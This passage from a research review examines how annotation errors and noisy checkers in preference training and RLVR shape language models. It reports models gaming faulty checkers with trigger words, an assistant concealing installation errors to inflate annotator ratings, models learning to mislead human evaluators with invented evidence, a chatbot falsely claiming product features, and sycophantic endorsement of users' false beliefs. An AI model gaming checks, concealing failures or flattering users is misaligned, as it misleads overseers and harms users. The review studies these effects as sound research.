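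That doesn't make the unstable labels annotator errors. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions general, asking for judgments of "quality" without defining it. An annotator could therefore think mainly about safety on one occasion and helpfulness on another without breaking any rule.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues came closest to counting mistakes and valid differences separately. For each of 500 items, their annotators marked whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and could choose more than one label if they thought several were justified. The annotators later judged their own explanations.

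The annotators stood by 89% of their 1,933 explanations. They gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item. The study classified 129 of these (15%) as errors because no annotator who gave the label stood by their explanation for it.

Removing the rejected explanations raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. An average item still had 1.5 labels that at least one annotator was willing to defend. If mistakes had caused nearly all the disagreement, alpha should have risen close to 1.

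The researchers also tried keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, which raised agreement to 0.69. But a majority can reject a valid minority reading or accept a bad argument. In one item, the text gave a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators had to decide whether the price could reach $5. One annotator labeled the item a contradiction, then rejected that reasoning on review. A lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two of the other three annotators still accepted the explanation.

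The 15% error rate doesn't carry over to preference labels, because the researchers took their items from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed, and because labels such as "contradiction" have definitions that an explanation can clearly violate. The procedure could still be useful. Suppose an annotator explains that they preferred an answer because it said how quickly antibiotics cure the flu. Developers can check that reason against the medical facts and the instructions, which they can't do with a bare preference label.

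A reason such as "it was shorter" is harder to check because it can't be wrong unless the criterion covers length, and the annotator will probably accept it again a month later. If many annotators give such reasons but the developers care about something else, the instructions are incomplete. A rejected explanation doesn't always prove an earlier mistake, because the annotators saw everyone else's arguments during the review and may have changed their minds.

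The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. At that pace, four annotators would need about 3,300 hours in total to label and review 10,000 pairs.

### What an agreement rate can establish

Suppose two annotators label every pair, and the criterion always makes one choice correct. Exactly one annotator is wrong whenever they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 19% means that at least 9.5% of the labels are errors. The true figure could be as high as 90.5%, because the annotators could also both be wrong every time they agree.

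A shared false belief can produce both high agreement and high error. If 60% of annotators hold the false belief about antibiotics, two randomly chosen annotators will disagree on 48% of the pairs where that belief determines the label. If 95% hold it, two annotators will disagree on less than 10% of those pairs, while the share of wrong labels rises from 60% to 95%.

The 9.5% minimum also no longer holds if the criterion leaves some choices open, because some or all of the 19% may then be honest disagreement.

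Discarding disputed pairs raises the agreement rate without necessarily making the labels more accurate. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the most disputed items from their direct comparisons, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. But when they removed items disputed in either format, the rate at which annotators matched their own choices across formats rose only from 60% to 62%. They also found that language models labeling the data tended to agree with one another more than people did, which they suggest may reflect a shared bias. A developer who keeps only undisputed pairs will discard honest disagreements and many random slips, but will keep the mistakes that all the annotators made.

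## What do random labeling mistakes do to the trained model?

Suppose annotators try to follow the criterion, but every label has the same probability e of ending up reversed, through a misclick or a moment's inattention. If annotators would prefer response A with probability P without these slips, a recorded label can favor A in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and recorded it correctly, with probability P(1 − e), or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped, with probability (1 − P)e. Adding the two gives

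observed preference for A = (1 − 2e)P + e

If A's true score is one point higher than B's, 73% of error-free labels would favor A. If 20% of labels flip, that share drops to 0.6 × 73% + 20%, or 64%. A reward model fitted to those labels learns a gap of 0.57 points instead of one.

Random mistakes shrink A's lead over an even split but don't reverse it as long as e is below one half. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows that the mistakes multiply this lead by 1 − 2e, which is positive when e is below one half. At exactly one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favor the worse response.

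Random label flips shrink large score gaps the most. With 20% flips, even a perfect response loses a fifth of its comparisons with a terrible one, so no gap can look larger than 1.39 points. The shrunken gaps also aren't additive. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, the flipped labels imply two gaps of 0.57 but a gap of 0.99 between A and C. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit all three exactly, although A still comes first and C last.

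In the antibiotics example, training at β = 3 with a one-point gap in favor of the correction cut agreement with the mistaken user from 20% to about 1%. With a gap of 0.57, the same training cuts it only to about 4%. Raising β to 5.3 would bring it back down to about 1%, so in this simple case random error has the same effect as weaker optimization pressure.

These figures assume unlimited labels. With 25 labels on the one-point pair, the majority favors the worse response 0.7% of the time without flips and about 8% with 20% flips. With 101 labels and 20% flips, that rate falls below 1%. As a rule of thumb, random flips multiply the number of labels needed to detect a small preference by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when the flip rate e is 20% and 25 when it is 40%. Developers rarely collect dozens of labels for one pair, but a reward model learns from many pairs that differ in similar ways,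 so random errors can still average out.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can test these predictions by corrupting some of a dataset's labels and training on the result. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues did this with HelpSteer2, using preferences on a seven-level scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels, then tested the reward model on two benchmarks that measure how often it scores the better of two responses higher. Guessing would score about 50%.

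If the original label favored A, its random replacement favors B only three times in seven, favors A equally often, and is a tie otherwise. Replacing a quarter of the labels therefore weakens the preference as much as flipping an eighth of them.

| Labels replaced at random | Flip rate with the same effect | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
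| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of its training labels replaced by random ones, the reward model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored about four points lower on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues' conclusion that performance at this level matches the baseline is therefore true only on RM-Bench. More strikingly, the model still did far better than chance when 75% of its labels were random.

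They also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves a label one level up or down. A coin toss decides the direction, so this report counts the error as random. Moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, which probably explains why shifting every label left the RewardBench score at 84.6%. Scores at lower shift rates varied between 80.8% and 82.9% without a clear trend, so differences of a few points in the table may be partly chance.

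In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a much larger experiment to test whether more labels compensate for noise. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In the noisy version, they sampled each label using the Bradley-Terry probability for the two responses' scores, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels contradicted the large model's ranking. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels and used those models for best-of-N selection.

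The large model's quality scores for the selected responses kept rising with the number of labels. They grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, as they did without noise, so each further improvement took many times more labels than the one before.

However, this noise was milder than you might expect from the 33.6% rate. Bradley-Terry noise mostly reverses labels on pairs with close scores, where a mistake matters least. The reward model's formula also assumes exactly this kind of noise, so with enough labels the fitted gaps would approach the true ones. Uniform flips at the same rate would have shrunk a one-point gap to 0.31, however many labels were collected.

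Noise may occasionally even help. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) developed a reward model that writes its own scoring guidelines for each response before scoring it. When they flipped 10 to 20% of its training labels, its best score on RewardBench was higher than with clean labels. They suggest that mild noise kept the model from relying on superficial shortcuts, but did not test this. The best score of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model declined as noise increased.

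With half the labels flipped, the Bradley-Terry model fell to chance, as the formula predicts. PaTaRM dropped at first, then partly recovered. It had already learned to score responses in an earlier training stage, and Jian and colleagues think it preserved some of that ability, so the recovery doesn't mean it extracted a preference from labels that contained none.

They also trained a more conventional model that reads both responses and predicts which is better. With clean labels, it scored 86.2% after 64 training steps and 86.5% after 160. With 20% of the labels flipped, it scored 84.0% after 64 steps and 87.2% after 160. In this case, the errors delayed learning without lowering the final score.

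### Training against an unreliable checker

In all these experiments except the one with simulated annotators, the original labels already contained an unknown number of mistakes. Researchers have more control in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a model's answers to math or programming problems and rewards the correct ones. They can start with a reliable checker and add exactly the errors they want to study. The analogy with preference labels is imperfect, because the checker grades individual answers instead of comparing two, and its grades train the language model directly, without a reward model.

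A checker can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). On average, a correct answer earns one minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrinks the lead in preference labels. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of this training and shows that when J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The paper's experiments on Python programming showed the same change of direction at zero.

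In practice, training can stop before the model catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that accuracy in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments ended at 14.6 to 16.0% with J at 0.3, compared with 20.8% with a clean checker. The effect also depends on the model. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

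A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Gupta and Joshi explain that training with the penalty settles at a point that depends on J, so running it longer doesn't necessarily close the gap. In the antibiotics example, agreement likewise settles at 4% instead of 1%. Preference training normally includes a KL penalty, so the claim that random errors only cause delay is too optimistic for it unless developers adjust the penalty.

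### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Errors that depend on what the model writes can lead to a very different outcome. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models answered about 20% correctly before training and about 90% after training with a reliable checker. The researchers then introduced one kind of checker error at a time.

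Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did some very frequent systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, so their arithmetic improved once they had found a way around the restriction.

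False positives were more damaging because they let a model earn rewards without solving the problem. In one test, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then reason much as before. Training compares several answers to the same question, so once nearly all earned the full reward, the model had little to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

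When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned to write Python-like code, which it could not run, and then give an arbitrary number as the result. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well answers containing the trigger do on the real task and how common such answers are before training. Rewarding a pattern that goes with wrong answers causes collapse if the pattern is common, but a rare pattern tends to disappear.

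The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the correct one, and training stalled. When the researchers halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the correct answer, the checker initially made fewer errors, but the models did worse. The one-sided errors apparently pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

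A checker can also make systematic errors that a model never learns to exploit. Weak software tests accept some faulty programs, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that such programs did not become more common during training in any of three model families. A faulty program may pass the tests for one task without using a trick that would work on others.

### Why some noisy data does lasting harm

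*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that models tolerate errors. Earlier researchers had reported that a model trained on entirely incorrect answer keys did almost as well on mathematics as one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly incorrect keys, found that at least 16% were right, and removed them, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Accuracy after training on these problems was 8 to 10% lower than after training on clean data, and no higher than after rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format.

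The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Five improved training algorithms did not solve the problem, including one that corrects for random reward errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rate.

The wrong keys were incorrect answers that the model itself had produced before training, rather than random flips, so the model was already inclined to give them. It earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones. Zhu and Kang describe a loop of confirmation bias, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already makes and gives it less reason to explore other solutions.

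In their survey, Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of results by the kind of error each used. Studies that found models tolerant of errors mostly used random flips, while Zhu and Kang used errors that matched the model's own. This difference explains much of the conflict. However, Gupta and Joshi class the second kind as errors a model cannot exploit, whereas Zhu and Kang say the model exploits them easily.

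They appear to mean different things by exploiting an error. In the arithmetic experiments, one word earned a reward on every question. With the wrong answer keys, each question rewarded a different mistake, so no single answer worked on all of them, but the model could still earn rewards by repeating mistakes it already tended to make. This may be why accuracy suffered without falling to zero. The formula for J can't explain that outcome. When every key is wrong, the checker rejects all correct answers and accepts some incorrect ones, so J is negative and accuracy should collapse. Yet with one attempt at each problem, the model still did better than before training.

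It is less clear which kind of experiment resembles human error. Zhu and Kang also examined 600 examples from a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones. These were real annotation errors, with causes such as ambiguous questions, so there is little reason to expect them to be random. Similarly, experiments that flip preference labels at random measure the effect of random errors, but they can't establish that annotators' actual errors are random.

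### Can random errors explain sycophancy?

Random labeling mistakes should make a reward model distinguish good answers from bad ones less sharply, but they shouldn't make it strongly prefer the wrong answer. The model should improve as developers collect more labels of the same quality.

Suppose the instructions put accuracy first, and annotators who made no mistakes would always choose the answer that corrects the user about antibiotics. For the reward model to favor the agreeing answer by one point, 73% of the labels would have to be wrong. If annotators made mistakes that often whenever an answer agreed with the user, but not elsewhere, their errors would be systematic rather than random.

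Random labeling mistakes can teach a model the wrong preference when few labels bear on it. If only five pairs in a dataset involve a mistaken user, and each label has a 20% chance of flipping, there is about a 6% chance that most of the five will wrongly favor agreement. A large dataset contains many rare features, so a model could pick up a few habits this way. But a new batch of labels would probably produce different habits, and a larger batch would remove most of them. Independent accidents are therefore unlikely to explain the tilt toward endorsing users' mistakes that Shapira and colleagues found in several public reward models, unless those models share training data.

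Random errors could, however, preserve an assistant's existing habit of agreeing with the mistaken user. If half the labels were flipped at random, the reward model would score both answers equally, and the assistant would agree as often as it did before preference training. With 20% of labels flipped, stronger optimization would still remove the habit, reducing agreement to below 1% at β = 6. If the reward model scored agreement higher, stronger optimization would instead make the assistant agree more often.

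## What happens when many annotators make the same mistake?

Suppose the instructions put accuracy first, but 60% of annotators believe that antibiotics cure the flu and prefer an answer that agrees with a user who says so over one that corrects the user. With enough labels, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. If instead every annotator knows that antibiotics don't cure the flu, but 40% of the labels flip at random, the model learns to score the correction about 0.4 points higher.

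More labels make both reward models' estimates more precise. With 100 labels on the pair, a 95% confidence interval for the first gap runs from just above zero to 0.8, which is only weak evidence that annotators prefer agreement at all. With 10,000 labels, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. The extra labels remove the doubt about what annotators choose, but they don't correct the false belief behind the choice.

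If the assistant agreed with the user 20% of the time before preference training, the randomly flipped labels would lower that to 7% at β = 3 and 2% at β = 6. The shared false belief would raise it to 46% and 74%, respectively.

Random mistakes would reduce the harm from the shared false belief. If a fifth of all labels also flipped by accident, the gap in favor of agreement would shrink from 0.4 to 0.24. A developer who removed the accidental flips but not the false belief would restore the gap to 0.4, and at the same β the assistant would agree more often than before.

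### From annotators' choices to the assistant's behavior

Shapira and colleagues work out how such a tilt reaches the assistant, starting from the trained behavior and going back to the labels. For a prompt that contains a mistaken belief, let A be 1 when a response agrees with the user and 0 when it corrects them. They prove that optimization changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(β × score)) / Z

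Z is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's responses. Cov is the covariance. If e^(β × score) is larger on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, Cov is positive and agreement becomes more common.

In the antibiotics example, 20% of the starting model's answers agree. If these answers score one point higher than corrections and β is 1, each has a weight of 2.72, while each correction has a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72, or 0.275, and Z is 1.34. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase in agreement of about 20 percentage points, to about 40%.

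The factor, here 0.2 × 0.8, is largest when the starting model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident of the facts is effectively protected because it rarely agrees with the mistake, but this holds only for weak optimization. With the same one-point gap, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would agree about 3% of the time at β = 1 and 80% at β = 6.

They show that under weak optimization, the direction of the change depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. Stronger optimization can reverse the direction because it gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreeing responses have the higher average, so under weak optimization (β = 0.2) their share rises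 from 20% to 22%. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), the few correcting responses that score 5 outweigh the rest, and the share of agreeing responses falls to about 8%.

The last step links the scores to the labels through what Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, and B is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs with one response of each kind. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes annotators' choices exactly and labels are unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting responses. Under these conditions, both are about 0.4 when 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing response in each pair.

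B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in 90% of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is slightly negative.

When people's choices don't fit a single scale, the sign of B may not show whether the fitted reward model favors agreement or correction. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which B is +0.32 but the model favors correction by 0.07 points. They prove that the model will still favor agreement if B is positive and large enough relative to the fitting error. They use the same analysis to derive a penalty on agreement that would stop optimization from increasing agreement.

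### Measuring the tilt in reward models

Shapira and colleagues found that agreement with the user scored higher than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The questions came from collections such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing responses when instructed to support the user's view and 64 corrections when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

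Agreement scored higher than correction slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The rates were similar for the largest reward model (about 7 billion parameters) and the smallest (0.4 billion). Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models hadn't simply learned to reward agreement.

The best-of-N check used responses from a different language model, and selection increased sycophancy only on the prompts where agreement had scored higher. The tilt measured on one model's responses therefore predicted how selection would affect another's.

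This is good evidence about what happens after a reward model acquires a tilt, but the experiment tested reward models rather than people, so it doesn't show that the labels caused the tilt. Differences in style could also have contributed, because Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, and they acknowledge that instructions to support the user may produce a more encouraging tone. Some prompts also contain no factual mistake. In one of the three they chose at random to display, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue.

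### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined human labels directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict annotators' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

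Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that a response would win, though truthfulness also raised its chances. The effects were small, with a single feature changing the probability of winning by at most about six percentage points, which corresponds to a score gap of roughly 0.24.

These labels aren't necessarily mistakes. Users are often right, and when they are, an annotator is correct to prefer the answer that agrees with them. The statistical model adjusts for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 assessed it.

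In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested the harmful case by collecting 266 misconceptions and producing persuasive responses that endorsed them, choosing the best of 4,096 candidates for each. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these responses above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

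Five crowd workers also compared each endorsement with the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so wanting to hear that they were right can't explain their choices. They had no internet access, and many of them presumably couldn't tell which answer was true. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one remedy, but that would help only with misconceptions that most workers recognize.

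Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N selection, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' misattributions and give biased feedback on their writing.

Later studies of human labels found weaker or less consistent effects. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. A response can comfort someone and still correct them, so this is only weak evidence of a preference for falsehood.

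*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separates users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. An AI grader assessed each claim and scored how much each response validated it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was more validating minus how often it was less validating.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
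|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter, because the preference for validation is modest and often largest where agreement is appropriate. But many of the pairs are ties. Among pairs that differed, the more validating response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, almost the same as the 60% in the opening example. A preference of that size can have a large effect after strong optimization. Whether the effect is harmful depends on how much of the preference is for validating wrong claims.

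In Chatbot Arena, the bias clearly extends to wrong claims, at least moral ones. Its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts, and OpenAI blamed short-term feedback from such users for the flattering GPT-4o update. HH-RLHF's paid workers chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment studied differences in values among people recruited in five countries. The last row of the table fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. But the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena, and the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right.

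Nor is +23.4 an error rate, since these voters only had to say which answer they preferred.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Human labels can't fully explain sycophancy if models are sycophantic before they are trained on any. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

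The title slightly overstates the evidence. Labels that reliably favored correcting the user should have reduced sycophancy. It stayed roughly the same, so preference training can't have put much pressure against it, either because the labels were divided or because few of them involved a mistaken user. The three models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference data may not resemble a large company's.

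Where preference data does increase sycophancy, the cause may be spread across the whole dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew with the number of training pairs, roughly in step with how well the model learned the preferences. A model needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to become as sycophantic as one trained on the full dataset, but more than 70% of the dataset could be removed without any effect. Because the effect grows with more data, it is systematic. However, the data was neutral, so annotators need not have endorsed anyone's false belief to produce it.

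### When annotators see only part of the work

An annotator can reason sensibly from incomplete evidence and still give the wrong label. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. The assistant can redirect error messages so that they never appear in the log.

Suppose the annotator values an untouched system at 0, a failed installation with a visible error at −2, and a failure that the assistant concealed at −3. An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing or that it concealed a failure. If the annotator puts the chance of concealment at 20%, an empty log is worth −0.6 on average, which is higher than the −2 for a visible error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 80% of labels would favor a concealed failure over a visible one. Annotators would favor the visible one only if they put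 the chance of concealment above two-thirds.

These labels are systematic errors. The annotators would have chosen differently if they had known what happened, but another thousand annotators with the same log and assumptions would make the same mistake.

Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, preference training favors the behavior that looks best given annotators' beliefs. If that behavior isn't the best, it must involve "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better by making annotators overestimate its work more than the best assistant would. In overjustification, it sacrifices real performance to keep them from underestimating its work. For example, users may prefer a short log, but if annotators suspect that a short log means the assistant skipped a step, the assistant learns to print a long one.

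Lang and colleagues tried to correct the labels by modeling what annotators could see, using simulated annotators whose beliefs they knew exactly. This led to the best behavior in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The labels therefore determine only an average of the values annotators place on the two outcomes, and collecting more comparisons cannot separate those values.

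Later theoretical work finds similar limits. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an evaluator that can't observe the truth can at best reward answers that match its own honest guess, which may differ greatly from rewarding truthful ones. More detailed instructions don't necessarily help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives the example of a judge that reads only the final answer to a worked problem. The judge can't tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that ends in the same answer, however long its list of criteria.

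*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that if a faulty checker is the only source of feedback, even a complete training record isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are correct. Solving the problem in each case requires information from another source, such as access to the hidden outcome or a more reliable judge for some of the examples.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

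Annotators' error rate can change as training changes the outputs they judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a passage was right. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

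Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and one with a reward model built for the task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Correctness barely improved in any version, but people's judgments changed a lot.

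| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, made more mistakes after the models were trained than before, so a few easily fooled people can't account for this. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while still being wrong.

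With the task-specific reward, more than half of all judgments were wrong, so a majority vote could no longer reliably correct them. Something similar happened in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which used an automatic checker. When the checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far below the rate at the end.

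There are serious doubts about how Wen and colleagues produced their question-answering models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but can't learn to answer correctly.

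They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on other details of the setup. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. The critics answer that those judges had other aids, and that the original researchers never mention the restriction in their paper.

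People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique, which did not repeat the human measurements, doesn't overturn that result. But it does make the experiment a poor guide to how often ordinary preference training has this effect. The question-answering result is better read as an extreme case of the problem that Lang and colleagues describe, in which the reward model receives an argument but none of the evidence. The critique applies less to the programming results, although training also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

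### Could working conditions bias a whole workforce?

Annotators may also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or exposure to distressing material could change which responses annotators reward. They suggest that unusually intense emotional validation in a model's responses might be one sign of this bias.

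Annotators' independent good and bad days would only add random error, but months of strain across most of the workforce would shift the average judgment. Shared conditions can also make annotators' errors correlated, so each new label adds less information. If the correlation between any two labels is 0.05, the average of 1,000 labels is about as precise as the average of 20 independent ones.

This hypothesis is still untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot responses. The same workers may do both jobs, but public preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what an annotator had just been reading. Agreement rates wouldn't settle the question either, because annotators under the same strain may share the same bias.

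## Can a model go wrong when every label is correct?

Yes, a model can learn the wrong thing from correct labels if the criterion leaves out something the developers care about, or if the reward model learns to reward a feature that merely tended to accompany the better responses.

### Approval now, harm later

Companies are increasingly interested in training on ordinary users' ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, which cost nothing to collect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for focusing on immediate preferences while neglecting longer-term effects, such as those on people's thinking skills and relationships.

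A person can report a preference truthfully without taking such effects into account. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

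There is no reason to think these people misjudged what they wanted. The title describes a decline in how rewarding it feels to deal with other people. That decline develops over time, and the evidence for it comes from the paper's other studies. A preference label based on the choice would be correct but would contain no information about the decline.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured such a gap in simulated shopping. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask a chatbot which products have it. The researchers scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. An AI judge stood in for customers and compared conversations as soon as they ended.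 As training on these judgments continued, satisfaction rose while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none on offer did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. One had learned from immediate judgments, and the other from judgments the AI judge made after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Buyers could return the product, and a return counted as regret.

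| Judgments used in training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Outcome score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first column of ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

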